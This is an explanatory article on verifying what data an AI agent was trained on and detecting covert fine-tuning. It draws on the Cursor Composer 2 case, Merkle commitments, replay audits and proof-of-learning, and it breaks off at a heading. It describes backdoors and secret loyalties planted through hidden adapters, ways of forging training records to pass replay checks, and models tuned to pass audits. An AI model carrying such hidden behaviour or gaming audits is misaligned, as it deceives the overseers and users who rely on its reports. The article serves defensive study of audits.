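# Verifying that an AI agent learned only from authorized data and was not covertly fine-tuned

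## What is being claimed, and about which parts of an agent

Verification of training data means checking a developer's account of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system learned from. A modern AI model acquires its behavior from examples, often billions of them, rather than from instructions written by programmers, and nobody can tell which examples were used just by looking at the finished model. Customers and regulators therefore depend on what the developer tells them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a developer could falsify this report. They call the remedy a "Proof-of-Training-Data", which is any protocol that lets a trainer (the party making the claim) convince a verifier (the party checking it) of what data produced a given model.

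In March 2026 the software company Cursor released Composer 2, an AI agent that writes and repairs code. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps using tools. Businesses that adopted Composer 2 relied on Cursor's launch announcement, which didn't mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer who goes by Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the product's traffic through a local server and reading the model's identifier, which contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery instead.) Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi K2.5, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

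The customer then knew only a little more. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and describes further training on "a large code-dominated data mix", without listing what the mix contains. Cursor named the base model in its own announcement of the next version, Composer 2.5, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review of that version, still lists the additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor can also hardly vouch for the data Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, the base model. Grác and Ukrop write in *Unpacking AI's black box* that even with a full "bill of materials" for a model, most users cannot check that it matches what the vendor shipped, or that the vendor did no hidden fine-tuning beyond what it stated.

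### How a model gets its weights

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units influences the next and that training adjusts. A toy model might have a single weight of 2 and multiply its input by it. If a training example has input 3 and correct answer 9, the model outputs 6, which is 3 too low. A common training rule changes the weight by a small step size times twice the input times the error, which here is 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 0.18. The new weight is 2.18, and the output for that input rises to 6.54. An example with input 1 and answer 11 would also have moved the weight by 0.18, so an inspector who sees 2.18 can't tell which of the two examples the trainer used. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, and its training repeated similar steps over an enormous amount of data.

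Models are trained in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as feeding a model very large amounts of varied data for weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on far less data, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the trainer scores what the model does instead of supplying correct answers, and the updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. Composer 2 went through all of these stages. Cursor continued the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on code, briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and then had it attempt many programming problems in simulated sessions, adjusting the weights based on the quality of its solutions. The "data" in that last stage are the tasks, the scoring rules and the model's own attempts, so a declaration that lists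 only documents would omit most of them.

A trainer can also leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the changes to a large table of weights as two thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has two tables of 1,000 by 16, or 32,000 numbers in place of a million. The trainer can ship the adapter as a separate file or add it into the original weights, leaving no separate file. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints during a long run in case of failure, and these later serve as evidence.

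### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Records of training are only useful if nobody can change them without detection. The basic tool for detecting changes is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns the word "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code. Two parties can therefore check that their copies of a model with a trillion weights are identical by comparing 64 characters.

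A commitment uses a hash to fix data without revealing it. Suppose a trainer joins a data file to a long random number and publishes the hash of the result on 1 March. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the file's content against the hash. In June the trainer gives an auditor the file and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash. A match shows that this is the file from March, but not that the trainer used it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the provider commits to both the dataset and the weights, then gives a cryptographic proof that training on that dataset produced those weights.

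A Merkle tree lets someone commit to many items at once and later reveal only one. With four documents, the trainer hashes each one, hashes the first two hashes together, does the same with the last two, then hashes the two results into a single root and publishes it. To show that document 3 belongs to the set, the trainer hands over that document, the hash of document 4 and the joint hash of documents 1 and 2, from which the auditor can rebuild the root. Showing that one document belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes.

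Showing that a document is absent from the training set takes a little more work. The trainer first sorts the documents' codes. If two adjacent codes begin with 3f and 8c, then a document whose code begins with 5b is not in the set. This holds only if the trainer sorted the codes honestly, and it rules out only exact copies, since changing one comma gives an unrelated code. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies hashing to the training run itself. Software running beside the trainer's program reduces the weights to a compact code at each update and chains these codes together with codes for the data.

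### Which parts of an agent can learn

The weights are one of several components of an agent. Composer 2 also has a system message with standing instructions, and a prompt that contains past user messages and recent file information. It has tools for reading and editing files, running commands and searching the web. Other agents keep a memory between sessions.

| Part | Example in a coding agent | What changes it |
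|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the base model | Training, or direct editing |
| Adapter | A small file tuned to one customer's code | Training of the adapter |
| Stored memory | A note that a certain test always fails on Mondays | The agent or its user, during normal use |
| Instructions | "Never push to the main branch" | Whoever may edit the text |
| Tools | Web search, command line | Whoever installs or replaces the software |

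In everyday speech, an agent has "learned" something whenever its behavior changes with experience. This includes learning through changes to its memory, or to its instruction file if it has permission to edit it. Learning by training changes only weights and adapters. Tools do not learn in either sense, though the agent may act differently if a search tool returns different pages from one day to the next.

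Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 ways of modifying a trained model along similar lines. Fine-tuning and adapters change parameters, while prompts and retrieved documents add context without changing any weights. They also consider how long a change lasts, which the mechanism does not determine. A prompt may disappear when the session ends, or a company may keep it in its product for years. They reasonably complain that people use "fine-tuning" to mean updating all weights, some layers, or only an adapter. The broad sense, any further training regardless of which parameters it changes, is the useful one for verification, because a narrow sense would let a developer truthfully deny fine-tuning and still ship a trained adapter.

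### Four claims

"We trained this agent on X and nothing else" sounds like one statement. It runs together several, and different evidence bears on each.

- Inclusion claim: the trainer used a given item in at least one of the updates that led to these weights.
- Exclusion claim: the trainer used a given item in none of those updates.
- Completeness claim: nothing outside the declared data and the declared procedure, starting point included, shaped the weights.
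- Identity claim: the agent now running is the one that the verifier audited.

Suppose a vendor sells a law firm an agent for reviewing contracts. The vendor declares that it trained the agent from an open base model on 10,000 licensed contracts, and that it used no contracts from a certain rival firm. If the vendor used all 10,000 contracts but also 300 private emails, none of them from the rival, then inclusion is true for every declared contract and exclusion is true for the rival's papers, but completeness is false because the emails were undeclared. If one of the emails had a rival contract attached, exclusion is also false, while inclusion is still true. If there were no emails, but a formatting error made the software skip 200 of the contracts, completeness is true because nothing undeclared shaped the weights, but inclusion is false for those 200. Identity, which concerns whether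 the deployed weights are the ones that were audited, can be true or false in any of these cases. The vendor may pass an honest audit and install different weights the following week, or it may keep running the exact file the auditor examined even though the declared training history was false.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust that would license training data, describes a developer that trains first on a privately scraped dataset and only then on the trust's data. This is a realistic example of the gap between inclusion and completeness, because everything the developer says about the trust's data is true but omits the scraped dataset. A completeness claim should therefore include the declared starting point. If Cursor declares that it started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the claim covers only what Cursor did afterwards. If the declaration is about everything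 the agent ever learned from, the claim also covers Moonshot's data.

Completeness implies exclusion for every item not on the declared list, whereas no number of exclusion claims about named items adds up to completeness. An exclusion claim also needs to specify what counts as the same item, since the trainer may have left out a file and used a translation of it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list the verification of training data among the unsolved problems of their field. (Cryptographers, Liu and Sharma among them, use "completeness" for something else, namely that an honest trainer always passes the check.)

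The identity claim can become outdated quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor collects user interactions with the current checkpoint, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. At that pace, a week-long audit would describe a model more than thirty checkpoints old by the time it finished.

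### Authorized data and covert fine-tuning

Data can be authorized in at least four ways: by a license from the rights holder, by the consent of the people it concerns, by a contract between vendor and customer, or by the developer's own approval for a particular training run. These can conflict. A developer may approve a file whose license forbids the use, and a customer's contract may rule out training on its code even where the developer's general terms allow it. Afdideh and colleagues note that European data protection law may impose duties of lawfulness, purpose limitation and transparency for logged user behavior. A claim that data was authorized therefore needs to specify who authorized it and for what use.

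Authorization and disclosure are also separate matters. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access to Kimi K2.5 through an authorized commercial partnership, and the model's license permits commercial use, though VentureBeat raises the possibility that Cursor did not at first meet the license's attribution terms. Cursor had not stolen the base model, even though customers had not heard about it. No technical test of a model can settle authorization by itself, because a licensed file and an identical pirated copy have the same effect on the weights. A verifier can hope to establish which data the trainer used, but whether the trainer had permission to use it depends on documents and law.

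Covert fine-tuning is fine-tuning that someone conceals from a party entitled to know about it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which rules out secret modifications even if a chief executive authorized them. An insider might add examples to a fine-tuning set, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect gets less vetting than pretraining data. An intruder with stolen credentials might replace the stored weights with an altered copy. A supplier might deliver an already altered base model. The developer itself may be responsible, and it is harder to check because it also keeps the records. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

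Covertly fine-tuning an agent takes little compute. Under European guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses one third of the original training compute. Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that techniques far below such a threshold can alter behavior substantially. The threshold may be sensible for assigning those duties, but it doesn't help rule out covert changes.

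People mostly fear that covert fine-tuning will plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A backdoor is planted behavior that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. For example, a coding agent might write sound code until it sees a certain variable name. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor (the principal) without operators, auditors or users knowing. The loyalty may depend on a narrow trigger or be active in every conversation, and it may consist of one fixed action or leave the model to judge what would serve the principal.

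Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built examples near the narrow end. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, reached nearly 100% after fewer than 1,000 training samples. The loyalty took longer to train, which Lamerton and Roger attribute to the complexity of the behavior.

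The definition above requires intent. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, and xAI called this unintended. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty by that definition. The shorter definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* requires only that outputs advance an actor's interests without disclosure, so Grok 4 might have met it. The stricter definition suits the present question better because "covert" implies that someone is hiding something.

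### Hard cases

Suppose a developer fine-tunes on text generated by another company's model. If the declaration lists that text, the completeness claim is true. If only the other company's model was trained on a particular novel, the claim that the novel was excluded is also literally true, even though the developer's model may have learned something about the novel from the generated text. Whether the text was authorized depends on the other company's terms of use. A declaration that names the source model is much more useful than one that lists only "synthetic data".

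An approved file may contain documents that an attacker planted. Inclusion and completeness are then both true and the training was not covert, but the model may still have a backdoor. This is probably the most important limit on the four claims, which concern only where the weights came from.

Leaked test questions are a far more common problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term data contamination for training a model on the questions later used to evaluate it, and reports that most developers neither track nor disclose it. Cursor notes that public coding tests often leak into training data because their makers draw them from public code repositories. It adds that OpenAI stopped reporting one well-known score after finding that leading models could produce the reference solutions from memory. The data may be authorized and the scrape declared, but the leak still violates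 the exclusion claim that the model was not trained on the test questions. Developers often leave that claim unstated, though every published score depends on it. Cursor built a private test from its own engineers' sessions, which it says avoids contamination completely, but customers have to take that exclusion claim on trust too.

An agent may behave differently after writing a note to its own memory, even though it has not been trained. Its weights and their hash stay the same, and every claim about the weights' history still holds. An identity claim meant to cover behavior therefore also has to cover memory, instructions and tools, and a claim that covers only the weights should be labeled that way. If the developer later trains on the notes, they become training data like any other.

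*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that someone with write access to the stored weights can also change a few of them directly, without training or data. Such a change makes a completeness claim false even though no hidden dataset exists.

### What a verifier gets to see

How much anyone can check depends on which of roughly three levels of access they have. Liu and Sharma call these levels open training, open weight and API. An API lets customers send requests to a model that runs on someone else's machines.

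A verifier with access to the records has a training transcript, consisting of the declared data in order, the settings and code, and the checkpoints. The verifier can use it for replay, which means repeating part of the run to see whether it gives the recorded result. Developers rarely give outsiders this access because the transcript contains most of what a competitor would want. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer can trust the verifier with it, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests using third parties legally bound to secrecy.

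A verifier who has only the weights can hash them, compare them with a reference model believed to be clean, study the model's internal activity, and run any test without the developer watching. The verifier has no record of how the model was trained, however, unless the trainer supplies some certificate with the weights. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a verifier with the final weights and such a certificate can check that test questions were not used in training, but also needs the training data to check what was used.

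A verifier who can only query the model sees its answers and sometimes the probabilities it assigned to each word. Liu and Sharma's method certifies nothing with this level of access, which is all that most paying customers have. The verifier must largely trust the provider even about which model is answering, because the model name in a message is a label the provider chooses, not a hash of the weights. Fynn identified Kimi K2.5 from such a label, which Cursor could have renamed.

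## Why "it learned from nothing else" is hard to establish

More access would have told Composer 2's customers more, but even a verifier with every file the developer has would struggle to establish a completeness claim. The argument for pessimism has four premises:

1. One example can prove that a trainer used an item, but "nothing else" is a claim about every possible undeclared item.
2. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, or nearly the same weights.
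3. Hidden training may change behavior only on inputs that nobody tests.
4. The party that holds the records is often the party under suspicion.

Later research has considerably weakened the second of these four, and the third is probably the hardest to overcome. If all four held without exception, a completeness claim would never be worth much more than the developer's word.

### One item against every possible item

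It can be easy to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests that a data trust plant secret pairs in the data it hands out, each made up of an input and the key a model should give in reply. If the key is a random ten-digit number, a model that never saw it has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, so a single correct reply almost proves that the developer used the trust's data. It is still unclear whether anyone can plant such pairs without the developer noticing. Even if they can, the test can't rule out other training data, because a model also trained on a private scrape would give the same reply.

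The verifier can also check whether the model learned from other items, but only if it knows which items to check. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, and secretly added data to one of the 18 segments of its training run, in some cases 50% more than they declared. They then applied a memorization test, which looks for the unusually low error a model has on text it has just seen. The test did not detect the added data because the verifier could only run it on the declared text.

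The best reply is that a verifier doesn't need to list the absent items if the declared ones account for the whole result. In the earlier one-weight model, a declared example moves the weight from 2 to 2.18. That example explains the whole change if the final weight is 2.18, but if the final weight is 2.25, something undeclared moved it by 0.07. Choi and colleagues detected the data they had added this way, by replaying the altered segments, even when the extra data came to only 5%.

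This reply is strong when the verifier replays all of the training, but that is rarely practical. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing so routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Replaying only a sample takes less computing power but can miss a modest amount of data added in a few places, which may be all that a covert fine-tune involves.

A full account of the computing would also weaken the premise. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that specialized AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to match each snapshot to a declared training run. A snapshot that matches none would point to undeclared training. Shavit acknowledges that the scheme, which is meant for large runs, does not cover fine-tuning existing models on small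 numbers of consumer chips.

### Different data, same weights

The main support for the second premise comes from research on machine unlearning, the removal of a training item's influence from a model, for example after a user withdraws consent. The surest method is to retrain without the item, which takes a lot of compute. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a trainer could instead leave the model unchanged and forge its training history.

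Training usually updates the weights once per batch, by the average of the changes that the individual items would produce, and another batch may have nearly the same average. The forger keeps all the checkpoints, finds every step whose batch contained the unwanted item, and lists a substitute batch B′ without it. Let g(w, B′) be the weights that result from updating weights w on that batch. The forged step passes a replay check if

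‖w_next − g(w, B′)‖ ≤ ε,

where w_next is the next recorded checkpoint, the double bars measure distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the error that the verifier tolerates.

Large batches help the forger because averages vary less as batches grow. If single-item updates have a total variance of σ², the chance that the average update from a batch of b items is more than ε from the overall average is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues proved that for data drawn from the same source, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 as batches grow, for any tolerance above zero.

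In a small experiment, they trained LeNet5, a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, on MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For training steps that had used a chosen image, they randomly sampled batches without it and kept the one that came closest to the recorded result. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about one millionth. When they restricted the search to 1,000 images, about a sixtieth of the collection, the error was still below one ten-thousandth. They concluded that even a complete training history cannot formally prove that the trainer left an item out.

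In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) later disputed how much a forger can achieve in practice. They considered exact forgery, where the substitute batch must give precisely the same update, and found conditions under which no such batch exists. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently. Every checkpoint they sampled met them, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable.

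Verifiers usually cannot insist on zero error, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared forging errors with the errors of honest replays. It used four models, with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, and three number formats, of which bfloat16 rounds most coarsely.

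| What the forger replaces | Number format | Forging error relative to the largest honest replay error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times larger |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times larger |
| One item in 2,000 | float32 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| One item in 100 | bfloat16 | Similar, or about 10 times larger |

A verifier who knows the normal replay error would easily catch the whole-batch forgeries. The last row is more worrying because a trainer hiding a single document needs to replace only one item per affected batch. The tolerance is also hard to set. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, replays on the verifier's own chip differ by about 10⁻⁸, but an honest record made on another type of chip could be off by 10⁻⁶. To accept that honest record, the verifier would have to raise the tolerance from 10⁻⁸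 to 10⁻⁶, which would also allow forgeries with a hundred times more error.

Suliman and colleagues also looked for exact forgeries that use invented data. Such forgeries exist for the one-weight model because a single number cannot determine both an input and an answer. A real network has many weights, and each adds an equation that the substitute must satisfy. They proved that for fully connected classifiers, no two different single examples give the same update. For larger batches there can be infinitely many solutions, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one made of valid images, with every pixel value in the allowed range, and they conjecture that finding one is infeasible.

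*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values that describe a data point, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, cutting the tolerance to a tenth cuts the volume to a ten-thousandth. The paper argues that a forger would have to use highly unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. This is plausible, but a forger searches for suitable data deliberately instead of drawing it at random, so the small volume alone does not rule out success.

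None of this work tested models close to the size of current agents. Kimi K2.5 has about 180,000 times as many weights as the largest model in Suliman and colleagues' experiments. A trainer also has cruder options than swapping batches. For example, Choi and colleagues point out that the trainer could falsely claim that training started from the final weights. They therefore want the verifier to check both that the recorded steps happened and that the trainer could not have built another valid history ending in the same weights. To rule out another history, they propose fixing the starting weights and the order of the data with a random seed computed from the dataset.

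A model's finished weights retain some information about its training data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 open models by the words their internal activity pointed to on 250 factual prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had a similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. This comparison may help show that two models share most of their data, but it is far too coarse to rule out training on 300 private emails.

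It is therefore hard to establish that an agent learned from nothing else when the verifier has only the finished weights. It is much easier when the trainer committed to the data beforehand and the verifier can replay the training steps on the same hardware with a tight tolerance.

### Behavior that nobody tests

Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models would look ordinary to an auditor who never posed as a user with the relevant extreme views. Fixed triggers can be even harder to find by chance. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 200,000 years. Owners can also prepare for a particular audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports attacks in which models do well on the auditor's data and badly on real-world data.

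A behavior too rare to turn up in tests can still matter. If an auditor draws 3,000 real conversations at random and finds no instance of a behavior, its rate in such conversations is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This is useful for checking for a bias that affects many customers, provided that the auditor would recognize it. It does not rule out a harmful backdoor, because the owner can supply the trigger at will, and a coding agent that inserts one security hole on command may do all the damage its owner wants.

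A better objection is that the tester may not need the trigger. Hidden training has to change some weights, and the change may be visible in the weights or in the model's internal activity even while the behavior is dormant. A high success rate at finding planted behaviors, by testers who don't know what was planted, would support this objection. Some theorems limit what such methods can detect.

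### When the suspect keeps the records

A trainer who wants to hide data already has the real training history and, as Thudi and colleagues note, needs to alter only a few steps, while someone who steals a finished model has to invent the whole history. If the run passed over the data ten times, hiding one item means forging about ten steps. A trainer can also refuse to hand over anything. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) describes a copyright dispute in which the trainer provides neither logs nor zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim). By then, the data owner can no longer mark the data that leaked. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, an outsider can do little to check that the deployed model is the audited one if only the developer has the final weights.

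Still, regulators often rely on records kept by the companies they regulate. Shavit gives the example of financial transactions, which companies must document to show that they followed the rules. Such records are useful when the company would find it hard to change them later or to make false entries match records that others hold. A hash published before training limits what the developer can claim afterwards. A cloud provider could also check the hash of the weights before running a model, though this does not help if the developer owns the hardware. Relying on the developer's records is much less of a problem once someone independent holds part of the evidence, but it remains just as serious if the developer assembles the whole record after a complaint.

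### How much a passed test should change belief

These difficulties rule out certainty, but a test can still be useful. If 50 of 1,000 agents (5%) have had hidden training, a test that detects 70% of them and raises no false alarms will catch 35. The other 15 will pass along with the 950 clean agents, so the chance that an agent that passed has had hidden training is 15/965, or about 1.6%. A test that catches nothing would leave that chance at 5%.

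If the prior chance of tampering is p and the test catches a fraction c of tampering, the chance of tampering after a pass is p(1 − c)/(1 − pc). A buyer who starts at 30% would still put the chance of tampering at about 11% after the agent passes the 70% test. To lower the chance from 5% to 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 98% of tampering. A second 70% test helps only to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. If the two tests miss cases independently, passing both lowers the chance from 5% to about 0.5%, but if they miss the same cases, the second pass adds nothing.

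The catch rate has to be measured against the kind of adversary the verifier fears. A test that catches 70% of careless fine-tuning may catch none done by someone who knows how the test works. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* gives an example with membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. When the trainer in its experiments disguised the traces of individual records, the test rated records used in training as less likely to be training data than synthetic records that were not used. Passing such a test should not reassure a verifier, however well the test works on honest trainers.

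### Adversaries who fear getting caught

Cryptographers traditionally assumed either that a party follows the rules or that it will do anything to break them. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell introduced an intermediate type, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many companies and governments. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties have at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat.

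In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it. If the first party corrupts one copy, it has a one-half chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine-tenths. These odds apply to each attempt, so someone who cheats in only 1% of runs faces the same risk in each of those runs. Cheating still succeeds when the inspection misses the corrupted copy.

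Choi and colleagues and Shavit both assume that the trainer is a covert adversary, which makes the verifier's job easier. If a trainer would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if caught, cheating loses on average once the catch rate exceeds G/(G + L). For a gain of $1 million and a loss of $9 million, that threshold is 10%. Passing a test with a 10% catch rate is very weak evidence that an agent is clean, since it lowers a 5% suspicion only to about 4.5%. The test is useful because it discourages trainers from cheating, which lowers the suspicion that a buyer should start with. If deterrence lowers that suspicion from 5% to 1%, a pass on the 70% test then lowers it to about 0.3%.

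Deterrence works only if the penalty is real. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original scheme, the honest party may detect cheating but be unable to prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi had addressed this in 2012 with a version that produces evidence any third party can check. An auditor of training data needs similar evidence, because a developer can blame a failed replay on hardware noise. Deterrence also does little against an intruder nobody can identify, or an insider who expects to leave the company before anyone finds the backdoor.

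## Checking a training record by repeating parts of it

To replay part of a training run, a verifier loads a recorded checkpoint, trains on the data the transcript lists next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. The confidence this gives in the whole run depends on how exactly the verifier can repeat a step and how many steps it has the resources to repeat.

### Proof-of-learning

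Replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed it so that the victim of a model theft could prove it had done the training. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the training settings, the list of items in each batch and hashes of those items. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent a training history that leads to them. Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computing as training the model honestly.

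Trainers usually draw a model's starting weights at random, so the verifier first runs a statistical test to check whether the recorded ones look like a random draw. In one experiment, an image classifier failed this test after an average of seven training steps, when its accuracy was still barely above chance. A trainer that starts from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model, and for any earlier model it was built on, back to a random start. For Composer 2, both Moonshot and Cursor would have to supply records.

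The verifier can't just repeat the whole run, because tiny hardware differences accumulate. Jia and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, then retrained it with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The second result was 96% as far from the first as an independently trained model would be. Software settings meant to make training repeatable reduced this only to 57%. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the error was about 0.1%. The verifier therefore replays short stretches and tolerates a small difference. To reduce computation, it replays only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, since a forged history probably contains at least one large change.

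Both compromises turned out to be weak points. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a forger can hide false steps inside the tolerance and influence which steps the verifier selects. The team, which included most of the scheme's designers, concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training behaves.

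Using proof-of-learning to check data raises a further problem, because it is meant to stop forgers who want to spend less than the original training cost. A developer hiding data has already paid for the real training and may be willing to spend more. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* still proposes proof-of-learning as the way to check that a developer used only the trust's data, but acknowledges that no version has a formal guarantee.

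### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to training data. Under their definition, the verifier must accept a true report of the dataset with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁, and must reject a false one with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂, whatever feasible computation the trainer has done to prepare it. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half.

Taken literally, the second condition covers a report that leaves out a single document, so a protocol that met it would show that a report is complete. Choi and colleagues do not claim to have such a protocol. They offer heuristic tests and concentrate on reports that misstate a substantial share of the data.

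The trainer hands over the training transcript, including the random seeds. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. To replay one, the verifier starts from the checkpoint w_start, trains on the declared data, arrives at w_replay, and compares this with the recorded checkpoint w_next:

error = ‖w_replay − w_next‖ / ½(‖w_replay − w_start‖ + ‖w_next − w_start‖)

The bottom of the fraction is the average distance the weights moved during the segment, so the error is a share of that distance. In the one-weight model from earlier, the declared example moves the weight from 2 to 2.18. If the record shows 2.1801 because of rounding, the error is 0.06%. If an undeclared example pushed the recorded weight to 2.25, the error is 33%. With a tolerance of 1%, the first record would pass and the second would fail. A record of 2.181, with an error of 0.6%, would also pass, even if an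 undeclared example had caused the difference.

The verifier can set the tolerance by replaying the same declared data several times and measuring how much the results vary.

### The memorization test

Choi and colleagues' memorization test is cheap enough for a verifier to run on every segment. It uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. The memorization score of an item is

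average loss on validation data − loss on the item,

where the validation data are texts that the trainer held out of training. Suppose the average validation loss is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.3 to 3.0. The document's score rises from −0.1 to 0.2.

The score usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item. Each update changes the weights to reduce the loss on the items in that batch. Later updates reduce the loss on other items and gradually undo some of the earlier reduction. The model also gets better at predicting text in general, but that lowers the validation loss too, so the subtraction removes this general improvement from the score.

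If the record is true, the items listed for a segment should have their highest average score at the checkpoint that ends that segment. If the trainer made up the checkpoint, there is no reason to expect a peak there. The verifier needs only a small sample of the items, 1% in most of the experiments.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, object that models may not always overfit briefly in this way. The evidence so far is encouraging for language models. Choi and colleagues found the peak in GPT-2 and in three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. It was clearer in the Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million, where it had nearly disappeared by the end of training, when each update changes the weights less. The peak also appeared on a second pass through the same data, though models that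 see a small dataset many times may need a different test.

### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues' data-derived seed should stop a trainer from building a second valid history, whether by choosing starting weights close to the final ones or by designing training items that push the weights in a convenient direction. The trainer computes the seed as

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r),

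where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items, ∘ joins the codes together, and r is a random number that lets the trainer run several experiments on one dataset. Public formulas then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become the validation set, so the trainer can't pick those either. A verifier can recompute the seed from the items' hashes without seeing the items.

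To design an item that pushes the weights from one particular point to another, the trainer has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that item. But changing even a comma in the item changes the seed, which reshuffles the whole dataset and gives the model new starting weights. The design would then no longer fit, and the trainer would have to start over.

The verifier also has to confirm that training followed the prescribed order. To check a segment, it finds the median rise in memorization score across the whole dataset, then counts how many of the segment's items had a larger rise. If the order was wrong, about half would, and the probability that at least 65 of 100 sampled items would do so by chance is about 0.2%.

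The argument that no second dataset will work is informal. It fails for very simple models because they end up at the same weights from any starting point, which large neural networks generally don't. A bigger problem in practice is that a trainer can compute the seed correctly from the declared data, follow the prescribed order, and still insert undeclared batches between the declared ones.

### Four kinds of false record

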